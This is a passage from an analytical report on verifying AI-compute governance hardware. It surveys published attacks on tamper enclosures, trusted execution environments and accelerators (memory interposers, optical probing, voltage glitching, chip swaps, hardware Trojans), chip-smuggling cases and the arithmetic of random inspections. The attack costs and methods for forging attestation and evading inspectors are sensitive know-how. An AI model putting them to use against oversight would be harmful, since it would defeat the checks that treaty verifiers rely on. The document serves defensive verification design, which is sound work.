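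The IAEA had wanted to replace the old seal for many years, so the Los Alamos tests were probably only one of several reasons for the change. Inspectors can verify the new seal before they leave, although Johnston's experience with electronic readers suggests that they should still look at the seal itself. Replacing seals as slowly as the IAEA did would be a problem for accelerators, because an operator would go through perhaps ten generations of hardware if the verifier took 50 years to replace a weak seal.

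### AMD's sensing die

AMD is now building a tamper sensor into the chip package. Manufacturers usually mount advanced chips face down, so removing the cooler exposes the back of the silicon. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so an attacker with laboratory equipment can observe the circuits from behind. In February 2026, AMD acknowledged an attack of this type on one of its older chip families in *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), and in September it acknowledged another in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026). AMD considers both attacks outside the threat model for those chips, but in September it advised customers at higher risk to consider a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure.

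On November 12, 2026, AMD announced three Versal "TR" chips designed to resist physical tampering. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second silicon die with sensors over the entire back of the main chip. If someone tampers with this die or removes it, the chip will not boot. The chips also have a detector for voltage disturbances, including those that affect two supply lines at once. AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

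Blocking the boot would be valuable against an overt operator, but its value depends on how hard it is to fool the main chip into accepting a damaged or fake protection die. Independent researchers will need samples to test this. AMD has not published detection or false-alarm rates, or explained how the chip responds if it is attacked while running.

The Versal chips also have much less computing power than data center accelerators. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, compared with 1,980 trillion for an H100. AMD's announcement gives no figures for size or power consumption. Chips of this class go into vehicles, cameras and military equipment, and probably use tens of watts, compared with 700 for an H100 and up to 1,200 for a B200.

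An accelerator's heat leaves through the back of the chip, where the protection die would go. Heat may be less of a problem there than it was with the plastic covers in the bench experiments, because silicon conducts heat hundreds of times better than plastic. A layer of silicon 0.5 mm thick would add only 3 to 4 °C to a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimeters, by the formula used earlier for the enclosure wall. The estimate leaves out hot spots and the bond between the two dies, and AMD has not disclosed its die's thickness. Heat alone does not seem to rule out a protection die for accelerators, but the die would cover only the processor and not the memory beside it in the same package.

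A more immediate use might be in the guarantee processor. The fastest Versal chip has far more computing power than Petrie and Aarne ask for and can perform post-quantum signatures in hardware. But a commercial AMD chip with several kinds of processors on it is a poor fit for a part that outsiders are supposed to audit completely.

### How much the lack of a public break proves

The enclosure of IBM's modules has gone decades without a published attack, but few attackers have had a module in their own laboratory, with spare units to practice on and months to spend. Most of the modules sit in guarded rooms that belong to banks, and the banks want them to work. The operator of a data center would have the laboratory, the spare units and the time.

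Silence is also weak evidence if successful attackers would keep quiet. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a chance b that a rival state can defeat an enclosure. If it can, the chance that the public would learn of it is q. After years without any such news, the verifier should revise its estimate to

b × (1 − q) / (1 − b × q).

With b at 50 percent and q at 10 percent, the estimate is 47 percent, so the lack of published attacks hardly changes it. If q were 80 percent, the estimate would fall to 17 percent. For bank modules, q is probably low, at least for attacks by states. Manufacturers keep the designs secret, and an intelligence agency that can open a module has good reason not to publish.

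Payment terminals show that a lack of published flaws can be misleading, since in their case it mostly reflected a lack of published research. Manufacturers had offered more than 200 types in Europe by 2008, and Drimer and colleagues believed that theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them.

Private tests also have limits. Johnston and Garcia point out that testers never know whether they have found the best attack, so they have no natural stopping point. Their clients often gave them a single seal and wanted it back undamaged. Manufacturers who test their own products tend to find few flaws. A verifier could make the lack of a known break stronger evidence of security by publishing the enclosure's design, paying people who report flaws, and giving independent laboratories dozens of units to destroy.

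## Published attacks on chips and memory

An operator that gets past an enclosure must still extract the attestation key, falsify the data that the key signs, or remove a restriction from the chip. Researchers and hobbyists have published attacks of all three types on hardware without a strong enclosure, including server processors, security chips and an Nvidia accelerator. The cheapest physical attacks target the memory of host processors, the ordinary Intel or AMD chips that load software and send work to the accelerators. Some of these attacks need less than $200 in parts. Reading the silicon takes a specialized microscope or an ion beam, either of which an attacker can rent.

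### Listening to a server's memory

Host processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that even the server's administrator isn't supposed to read or alter. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before sending it to memory, and signs attestation reports about the software inside. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, which is meant to let customers run software without having to trust the companies' staff.

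The memory is on modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. In the autumn of 2025, two research groups published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to manipulate signals on their way to the memory. KU Leuven reports that the interposer cost less than 50 euros and extracted sensitive data from protected areas on both Intel and AMD servers. The attack leaves no trace, so any evidence for an inspector would have to come from the enclosure.

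WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. It extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The test-equipment maker Keysight, in *Security Highlight* (2025), puts the cost of the interposers for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

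A few weeks later, the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that costs less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could build from second-hand equipment. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked on any computer. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from software running inside the TEE.

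In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, which can't include building the equipment. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which would stop many burglars but not an operator, who has that control from the start. Schneier argues that the need for physical access is no excuse, because TEEs are supposed to protect against people who have it.

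These prices cover parts and equipment, not the researchers' time. Even for equipment alone, cost estimates can be unreliable. A 2020 paper put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, so a verifier who relied on that figure would have overestimated what Chuang and colleagues spent by a factor of at least 170.

### Why current processors will keep the weakness

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope, so they do not treat them as flaws they have to repair. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position, and lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors, and the Xeon 6, as the DDR5 platforms concerned. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. Both companies expect the cloud provider to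 guard the building, but in AI governance the party guarding it may be the one that cheats.

The weakness comes from the way the processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the result depends only on the key, the location in memory and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

If the processor writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted data is identical. Someone monitoring the memory can therefore recognize repetitions and gradually work out secrets from them. The processor also can't detect when the memory returns an old copy instead of the latest data, since both decrypt correctly.

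Adding a counter that changes with every write would make each encrypted version different. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had this kind of protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Server versions have to protect up to a terabyte. Keeping an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would take up an eighth of the memory, or about 128 gigabytes per terabyte. Designers can compress the counters, but the processor still has to fetch them, check them and protect them from tampering.

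Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current processors. A full repair requires new hardware, so servers already in use will keep the weakness.

### What a forged host report does to Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's accelerators sign their own attestation reports, but in the systems that Chuang and colleagues tested, the customer also relies on the host processor to confirm which accelerator is doing the work and which software is sending it jobs. Once the researchers could forge the host's report, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a notebook tool and a chatbot interface without any TEE protection, and the customer's checks still passed.

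The attack did not require the accelerator's key. The accelerator's signature was genuine, but the host's statement about where the accelerator was and what it was running was false.

A verifier that had a list of every accelerator at a site and required a report from each would be harder to fool, since a report borrowed from accelerator A could not stand in for B's. But B could still submit a genuine report while the host gave it undeclared work, because the report covers B's firmware and settings and doesn't identify the model B is training.

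TEE.fail matters most for the quickest of the four ways of adding a guarantee processor, in which software on the host keeps signed records. Petrie and Aarne already doubted that this approach would withstand a sophisticated operator with full access. After TEE.fail, an operator doesn't have to be very sophisticated to defeat it, unless an enclosure also protects the host and its memory. Any system that logs training runs with keys in the host processor has the same problem.

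### Memory inside the accelerator's package

An interposer of this type doesn't fit an H100, because the memory doesn't plug into a slot. The manufacturer mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor in the same package. The contacts on a DDR5 module are 0.85 mm apart, while those under an HBM stack are about 0.055 mm apart. The H100 has more than 5,000 data lines to its memory. To insert anything between the processor and the memory, an attacker would have to take the package apart and reassemble it to within a few hundredths of a millimeter. Nobody seems to have published such an attack.

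Nvidia relies on the difficulty of getting a probe into the package and leaves the H100's memory unencrypted even in confidential mode. An attacker who succeeded could read the data directly. Keeping the memory inside the protected package still avoids most of the 15 percent encryption overhead estimated earlier for an enclosure around the processor alone.

The host processor remains the easier target. Even a perfect package around the accelerator doesn't protect a report that the host signs. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use its own Grace host processors, whose memory is soldered to the board, so an operator can't plug an interposer into a slot. The operator would have to unsolder the memory or attach a probe to the board, which is slower but still ordinary work for an electronics laboratory. A flexHEG could instead take measurements in the guarantee processor and use the host only to pass them on.

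### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. An interposer drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly labor. Someone with access to the server can install the interposer in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

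DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers read a protected virtual machine's private memory and left the machine running with no sign of tampering, though this works only in TDX's default mode. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of trusted software, and Intel's hardware signed a report containing that false fingerprint. This second attack works even in TDX's optional, stronger mode.

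DDRop confirms Petrie and Aarne's warning that an operator can corrupt the data an attestation key signs without extracting the key. Storing the key more securely would not have prevented the attack. DDRop's board designs and firmware are public, so the next attacker can skip most of the development work.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. A chip derives a different key for each firmware version so that a report can prove the firmware is current. Someone with the secret can calculate the key for any version, so an update no longer restores trust. In another software attack on AMD's TEE, described in *Mior* (2026), a malicious operator can read and modify protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

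An enclosure doesn't stop software attacks like these. Attacks can also get easier over time. In 2021, Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin obtained the same type of secret from AMD server processors, including those of Milan's generation, by disturbing the supply voltage. Five years later, software alone was enough to obtain it from Milan.

For existing machines, researchers mostly propose verifying where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check whether a server is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* points out that interposers are harder to use in closely guarded data centers. Relying on location may work for customers who trust the cloud company more than they trust a stranger, but a treaty partner would need guards who don't answer to the operator.

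### Opening a chip and reading it

An attacker who wants a key that never leaves the chip may have to look for it in the silicon. For small chips, the attacker first removes the plastic or ceramic package, usually with acid or a milling tool, which is called decapping. For accelerators mounted face down, removing the cooler is often enough to expose the silicon.

Contact probing means touching a wire inside a chip with a very fine needle. In 2010, the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky demonstrated it on a chip from Infineon's SLE 66 family, which protected keys in personal computers and was designed to resist such attacks. He opened the package, got past the protective wiring on the surface and tapped the lines that carried data inside the chip. He took six months to develop the attack. Infineon responded that it had known this was possible, but that the skill required made it unlikely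 to affect many users. A state that wants to defeat a treaty can hire people with that skill.

Optical probing lets an attacker read signals inside a chip without touching its wires. The attacker shines infrared light through the silicon, and the light a transistor reflects changes slightly with its voltage. In 2017, Shahin Tajik, Heiko Lohrke and colleagues in Berlin used this method to defeat the encryption of a 28-nanometer Xilinx programmable chip. They worked through the back of the chip with a commercial failure-analysis microscope and didn't have to thin or polish the silicon. They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days, including the time to find the relevant circuits.

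A year later the group used a related laser technique on a newer, 20-nanometer Xilinx chip. The chip keeps its 256-bit decryption key in a small memory with its own battery. The researchers read the key while the rest of the chip was switched off, and estimated that the attack took less than seven hours to develop. Neither technique damages the chip. In 2026 AMD, which now owns Xilinx, acknowledged two optical attacks from the same line of research.

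These results suggest that Ansari was optimistic to assume that only states with specialized laboratories could work systematically on bare silicon. The Berlin group needed a specialized laboratory, but it was a university group using equipment that chipmakers buy for routine debugging.

An attacker can use a focused ion beam to cut wires inside a chip or deposit new ones. In 2013, a team that included Tarnovsky and members of the Berlin group showed that an attacker can edit and probe circuits from the back of the chip, which avoids any protective mesh on the front. Circuit editing is probably the most direct threat to a built-in restriction, because the attacker could disconnect the part that enforces it and keep a working accelerator.

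Petrie's design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip would make these edits very laborious. If each block took ten minutes of beam time, one chip would take 69 days of continuous work. The edits would also have to be extremely reliable. If each edit had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all 10,000 succeed would be 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. However, disabling only some of the blocks might be enough, and the calculation doesn't apply if the blocks share a signal that the attacker can change in one place.

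### Buying and renting the equipment

New optical probing systems and focused ion beams cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million, but universities and commercial laboratories rent out time on such instruments, so an attack can cost far less. A reasonable guess at the rate is $100 to $500 an hour. Ten eight-hour days would then cost $8,000 to $40,000, and seven hours would cost $700 to $3,500. The table applies this rate to the two Xilinx attacks and compares them with the other cases that have a published time.

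| Target | Equipment | Cost, without development labor | Published time | Did the device survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server with DDR4 (WireTap) | Interposer, second-hand electronics | Up to about $1,000 | 45 minutes | Yes |
| Intel server with DDR5 (TEE.fail) | Interposer, old logic analyzer | Under $1,000 | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Intel server with DDR5 (DDRop) | Interposer | $159 | Minutes to install | Yes |
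| Xilinx chip, 28 nm | Optical probing microscope | $8,000 to $40,000 in rent | Under 10 working days | Yes |
| Xilinx chip, 20 nm | Laser microscope | $700 to $3,500 in rent | Under 7 hours | Yes |

The times aren't all comparable, because those for the Xilinx chips include developing the attack, while those for the interposers exclude building the equipment. Attacking a second Xilinx chip of the same model should therefore take much less than the time listed in the table.

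Renting time on a microscope could expose a covert operator, because laboratory staff may recognize an Nvidia accelerator and wonder why a customer wants to examine its key storage. Buying a microscope keeps the work in-house. A company that can afford a $10 billion data center can easily spend $2 million on one, and a second-hand one may cost much less. States with a chip industry already have many of these instruments and the people to run them.

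### Disturbing a chip until it makes a mistake

In a fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip with a voltage change, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, trying to make it skip or misread a security check. The chip usually keeps working afterwards, and the equipment can be very cheap.

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi publicly offered a prize for extracting a secret from the antifuse memory of its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar and has built-in detectors for voltage disturbances. The company later doubled the prize to $20,000, and by the end of the year it had four valid entries. Two used voltage faults, and one used a laser setup that its owner had built on a small budget. The fourth, from the security company IOActive, read the antifuses with an ion beam. Separately, a team that Raspberry Pi had hired broke the chip with electromagnetic pulses.

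Raspberry Pi had learned about five attacks by the time it announced the results in January 2025, for at most $80,000 in prizes plus the hired team's fee. That is cheap compared with the certifications discussed earlier, though the chip's open documentation probably helped the entrants. IOActive's result matters for the design of governance hardware because antifuses are a popular place to store keys. Its method destroys the chip, but an operator that only wants the key could accept that loss. The operator might then sign reports as the destroyed accelerator for months, as long as no one inspects the hardware in person.

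The evidence most relevant to AI governance comes from a cryptocurrency mining card. Nvidia's CMP 170HX contains the same die as the A100, its leading AI accelerator in 2020, but Nvidia disabled much of the memory and computing power. In November 2026, the hardware researcher Kate reported removing these limits with voltage faults (*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*). The card's usable memory rose from 8 to 80 gigabytes, and in one test it ran about 18 percent faster than an ordinary A100 because more of its computing blocks were active.

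The modified cards still worked, and two of them could communicate over NVLink, which makes the result most useful to an overt operator. However, two working cards don't establish a success rate, and the result concerns performance limits rather than attestation keys.

Nvidia had set some of the limits with fuses, but blowing certain additional fuses on this die relaxes a restriction. Kate argues that in a secure design, blowing a fuse should only add restrictions. Designers of governance hardware could adopt this rule with little difficulty. The antifuse shutdown that Petrie and Aarne propose already follows it, since an attacker who triggered more antifuses would only damage the chip further.

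Two months earlier, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) had shown how to unlock the same card through flaws in its firmware. This method restored the card's full computing performance and 64 gigabytes of memory without a physical attack. The voltage faults added the remaining 16 gigabytes and several other features, so an operator that mainly wanted computing power might not have bothered with the faults.

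The die had been on the market for six years by then, which supports the earlier point that a long period without published attacks proves little. According to Kate, another researcher had independently found the same voltage weakness, so others may have known of it without publishing.

### From small chips to a large, hot accelerator

The A100 die measures 826 square millimeters, slightly more than the H100's, and belongs to the 7-nanometer generation. The H100 is one major generation newer. Kate's result shows that size and power alone don't prevent a brief change in voltage from disturbing a chip, though one might expect this to be hard when the chip draws hundreds of watts and has many capacitors to smooth its supply. Nvidia may have improved the protection in later chips, and nobody seems to have published a comparable physical attack on an H100 or B200.

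Optical probing gets harder as circuits shrink, because the wavelength of the light stays the same. The Berlin group's resolution was about one micrometer. In the 28-nanometer generation, a standard memory cell takes up about 0.127 square micrometers, so a spot one micrometer across covers about six cells. In the 5-nanometer generation, which includes the H100's process, a cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometers, so the same spot covers 37 cells and the attacker would see a mixture of their signals.

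Better optics recover much of the lost resolution. Failure-analysis laboratories place a special lens directly on the silicon, which can bring the resolution down to about 0.2 micrometers. A spot of that size covers only one or two of the newer cells. The attacker also doesn't need to resolve every transistor. Fuses have shrunk much less than ordinary logic, and the wires that carry a key at startup may lead through larger, slower circuits that are easier to observe. To benefit from the small feature size, a designer would have to build the key storage and everything that handles the key from the smallest transistors, and spread them among other busy circuits.

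The cooler blocks the microscope's view of the chip, but without it an accelerator at full load would overheat within seconds. Heat is less of an obstacle to reading the attestation key, because the chip loads the key while starting up, when it uses far less than 700 watts, and the attacker can run it slowly or keep restarting it. Observing a guarantee processor during a real training job would be difficult because the attacker would need both a view of the silicon and full cooling. However, an operator that has the key no longer needs to watch the job.

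Chipmakers have the same problems when they look for faults in their own products. Nvidia and its suppliers need to see inside new accelerators, so toolmakers keep adapting their instruments to smaller features and hotter chips. The attacker can buy these instruments a few years later, often second-hand.

Some changes in manufacturing favor the defender. Intel now makes processors that receive their power from the back, which puts layers of metal between an infrared microscope and the transistors. AMD is adding a protective die to the back of some chips (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). Future accelerators may be much harder to read optically if their makers adopt either approach. An attacker could still use electron beams, which resolve finer details than light but need a vacuum and more preparation, and are more likely to ruin a $40,000 accelerator.

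## Chip substitution and inspection by sample

An operator that can't breach an enclosure may be able to bypass it by putting a different accelerator behind its wall, showing inspectors a copy, or obtaining accelerators before anyone seals them. These methods need much less laboratory equipment than reading a key from silicon, and the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of them work.

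### Ways around an intact enclosure

In a module swap, the operator opens a genuine enclosure, perhaps during a repair, and replaces the governed accelerator with another one. The replacement can sit idle and accurately report this while the original trains a model elsewhere. A counterfeit is a copy of the whole device, including the enclosure, that fills the slot in the rack when inspectors visit.

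Someone at the design company, foundry or assembly plant can build a weakness into a device that still comes off the real production line with a real key. An operator can also report a working accelerator as lost or broken, then attack it at leisure in a building the inspectors don't know about. Accelerators diverted before sealing never get an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofits may need extra supply-chain security for this reason.

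Giving each device a unique key helps inspectors detect some chip substitutions. The inspector sends the device a random number, the device signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key recorded at the factory. A counterfeit has no such key unless the operator has extracted one from a real device. A counterfeit without a key could still forward the number to the real device in another building and pass back the answer, so the inspector should unplug the network cables and block radio signals before sending the number.

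The same check exposes a module swap only if the accelerator has its own key and the verifier has recorded which guarantee processor it belongs with. If only the guarantee processor has a key, the operator can replace the accelerator next to it and the signature will still be correct. A PUF cover adds evidence that nobody has cut through the wall, provided the inspector's check uses the key derived from the cover.

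| Route | Does checking the key or PUF expose it? | Other ways to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Module swap | Yes, if the accelerator has its own key or the swap damages a PUF cover | Witnessed repairs |
| Counterfeit | Yes, unless the operator has a stolen key or forwards the question | Close physical examination |
| Alteration in manufacture | No | Testing and imaging random samples |
| False report of loss or failure | No, it only confirms that the device is absent | Requiring the failed device back |
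| Diversion before sealing | No, the device is not on the verifier's list | Counting chips at the factory |

### Dummy servers and invented brands

The most detailed case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three people used a company in Southeast Asia as a front, and that company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for delivery to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

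The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Super Micro's own auditors. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. One auditor was allegedly out enjoying himself when he should have been at an inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. In December 2025, before a US Department of Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas.

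One of the two, the Taiwanese broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

In another case, smugglers disguised real chips as other goods. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the network relabeled Nvidia chips with a nonexistent brand and declared them as generic computer parts.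 One defendant also allegedly helped organize sham inspections.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators had entered China. Nvidia employees were reportedly among those indicted (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). In October, the US Department of Justice announced another arrest, over servers that allegedly reached China through third countries with false paperwork (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

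These are all export-control cases involving ordinary accelerators, so they don't test enclosures or PUFs. They do show that diversion can reach a scale that matters for training. If a server with eight accelerators costs $500,000, then $510 million buys about 8,000 accelerators, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The cases also show the weakness of inspections that rely on counting boxes and reading stickers. The replicas did not work, so asking any one of them for a signature would have exposed it.

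### Changes made during manufacture

A state that can influence a factory might prefer to alter the chips themselves by adding a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of chip supply chains, considers external design houses, foundries, assembly plants and equipment makers, any of which could employ someone willing to make such a change.

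Some changes to a chip do not show up in an ordinary optical inspection. Chipmakers create transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, Schneier (2018) drew attention to research by Georg Becker and colleagues, who changed only the dopants of a few existing transistors. The altered transistors give a fixed output, but all the wiring looks normal. Becker and colleagues applied this to the published design of an Intel random number generator. The altered generator would pass its built-in self-test while producing numbers with as little as 32 bits of real randomness.

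An accelerator that used such a generator to create its attestation key would have only about four billion possible keys. Whoever planned the change could try them all on an ordinary computer and find the one that matches the public key, without breaching the enclosure.

Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal changed dopants once the chip's upper layers are removed. Endres Puschner and colleagues later tested whether imaging finds changes that are easier to see, by comparing electron microscope images of four chips against design files that differed slightly from them. They found 37 of the 40 differences. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, the most modern of the four, and the H100 uses a process several generations newer. This favors a small guarantee processor made with an older process, if it can still be fast enough.

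Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can image only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. For a million accelerators at $40,000 each, this would use up at most $40 million of hardware, or 0.1 percent of the total. They calculate that if an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 63 percent. (Their footnote mislabels this as the chance that it includes none.) For 20 altered devices, the chance is only 2 percent.

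Aarne and Petrie also propose that a party other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and that devices be assigned to customers at random. Random assignment makes it difficult to target a particular buyer with a bad batch, or to obtain such a batch. In 2024, Israel targeted Hezbollah by using front companies to sell it thousands of pagers with explosives inside. Aarne and Petrie think that with all these measures, production would probably not be the weakest link.

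The verifier has to supervise the sampling too. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, points out that a buyer who orders spare chips and tests them can't convince anyone else, because the manufacturer and the operator may be working together.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study published in April, is the broadest recent review. Ilhan and colleagues cover attacks from design through fabrication and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets. Because the study surveys existing methods and does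 not trial a verified factory, it supports layered checks but does not show how many altered chips would get past them.

### The arithmetic of random inspection

Once the devices are in a data center, inspectors again have to choose some at random. Suppose the operator has tampered with a share p of them, and an inspection of a tampered device detects the tampering with probability d.

1. The chance of picking a tampered device is p.
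2. The chance of picking one and noticing the tampering is p × d.
3. The chance that a single inspection finds nothing is therefore 1 − pd.
4. The chance that n independent inspections all find nothing is (1 − pd)^n.

The chance of catching the operator at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − pd)^n.

If the operator has tampered with 1 percent of the devices and inspectors examine 300, they have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one tampered device, provided their inspections are perfect (d = 1). The chance falls to 78 percent if they miss half of the tampered devices they examine (d = 0.5). For a 95 percent chance, the number of devices inspected, n, has to be roughly 3 / (pd), where p is the fraction tampered with. The table gives the numbers for a site with 20,000 accelerators.

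| Tampered devices | Share of the site | Inspections for a 95% chance, d = 1 | Inspections for a 95% chance, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (the DeepSeek-sized run) | 10.2% | 28 | 57 |
| 200 | 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 20 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same device twice. If they avoid repeats, they need slightly fewer inspections, about 2,800 instead of 3,000 for 20 tampered devices.

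Large hidden training runs are therefore easy to catch at a single site, if the inspections are reliable. They are harder to catch in a national fleet, because the same number of devices is a smaller share of the total. Among a million accelerators, 2,048 are about 0.2 percent, and inspectors would need almost 1,500 perfect inspections instead of 28.

The 78 percent figure also depends on inspectors missing tampering independently on each device, but a prepared operator would use the same method on every device. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that inspectors can always detect this method or that they never can. The average d is still 0.5, but the chance of catching the operator with 300 inspections is half of 95 percent, or about 48 percent, and more inspections can never raise it above 50 percent. This is a realistic concern because Johnston and Garcia knew of no way to detect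 about 15 percent of their attacks on seals. The verifier would gain more from a second method of inspection than from a larger sample.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that sampling favors the verifier because a covert adversary has to evade every random check. That holds if the evidence is unambiguous. But if 1 percent of the enclosures at an honest site have suspicious scratches from shipping or repairs, 300 inspections will find three on average, so the verifier can't treat one scratched enclosure as proof of tampering.

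### When a few devices are enough

If the operator tampers with a single device out of 20,000 and inspectors examine 300, even perfect inspections have only a 1.5 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would have to examine 19,000 devices to have a 95 percent chance. By the deterrence rule given at the beginning, an operator that would lose ten times what it could gain from cheating should accept a risk of up to 10 percent. It could tamper with six devices at a risk of about 9 percent, but a seventh would raise the risk to just over 10 percent.

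Six accelerators are too few to train a frontier model, but Aarne and Petrie write that even a few tampered chips would allow some violations of rules on using or fine-tuning a model, and that stealing a model's weights may take only one. Sampling therefore helps enforce limits on large training runs but does little to protect weights.

Repeated visits help when the operator has to keep its tampered devices in place, but not when a theft takes only one day. If inspectors examine 300 devices at random each month, and always recognize a tampered device when they examine it, their chance of finding at least one of 20 tampered devices is 26 percent per visit and 97 percent over a year.

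### Keeping count from the factory to the scrapyard

Inspectors need a complete list to draw a random sample. Aarne and Petrie propose a register that records the owner, and ideally the location, of each governed accelerator. It would also cover powerful ungoverned chips, data centers, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment. For each governed device, the register should include its public keys along with its serial number, because someone could use a hair dryer to remove a serial number sticker and put it on another device. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to build some of this. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports on a proposal by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna for proving where a chip came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since.

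Counting has to start before the chips are enclosed. Factories discard many chips as defective and closely guard their yield, the share that works. If a factory makes a million accelerator chips and understates its yield by one percentage point, it can divert 10,000 working chips without creating a discrepancy in its records. Supervising the destruction of rejected chips would prevent this. Comparing the chip count with the supply of high-bandwidth memory might also prevent it, since each H100 needs five working stacks. Sealing the accelerator in the factory that assembles it leaves the fewest opportunities for diversion. Aarne and Petrie propose shipping parts between factories in tamper-evident packaging.

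They suggest monitoring the data center with cameras that the operator can't tamper with, checking each device's approximate location, and keeping a log inside each device of when it was on or off. The operator would have to explain any long period without power. If the devices run on expiring licenses, the authorities could stop renewing the license of any device that is not where it should be.

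The verifier could send a witness to every repair. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 racks would need three or four witnessed repairs a day, enough to keep someone there permanently. It would be easier to let the operator replace a whole sealed module with a registered spare, and have the verifier collect the failed modules. The operator would never open one, and the verifier could check the books with a simple balance:

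missing = delivered − in service − in storage − awaiting collection − destroyed under supervision.

Without collection of failed accelerators, an operator can accumulate working ones by falsely reporting failures. If about 7 percent of accelerators fail over four years, as in the earlier example, a site with 20,000 loses around 350 a year. An operator that reported twice that many failures would gain 350 working accelerators a year and would need about six years to accumulate 2,048. At the same rates, a state with a million accelerators could do it in six weeks.

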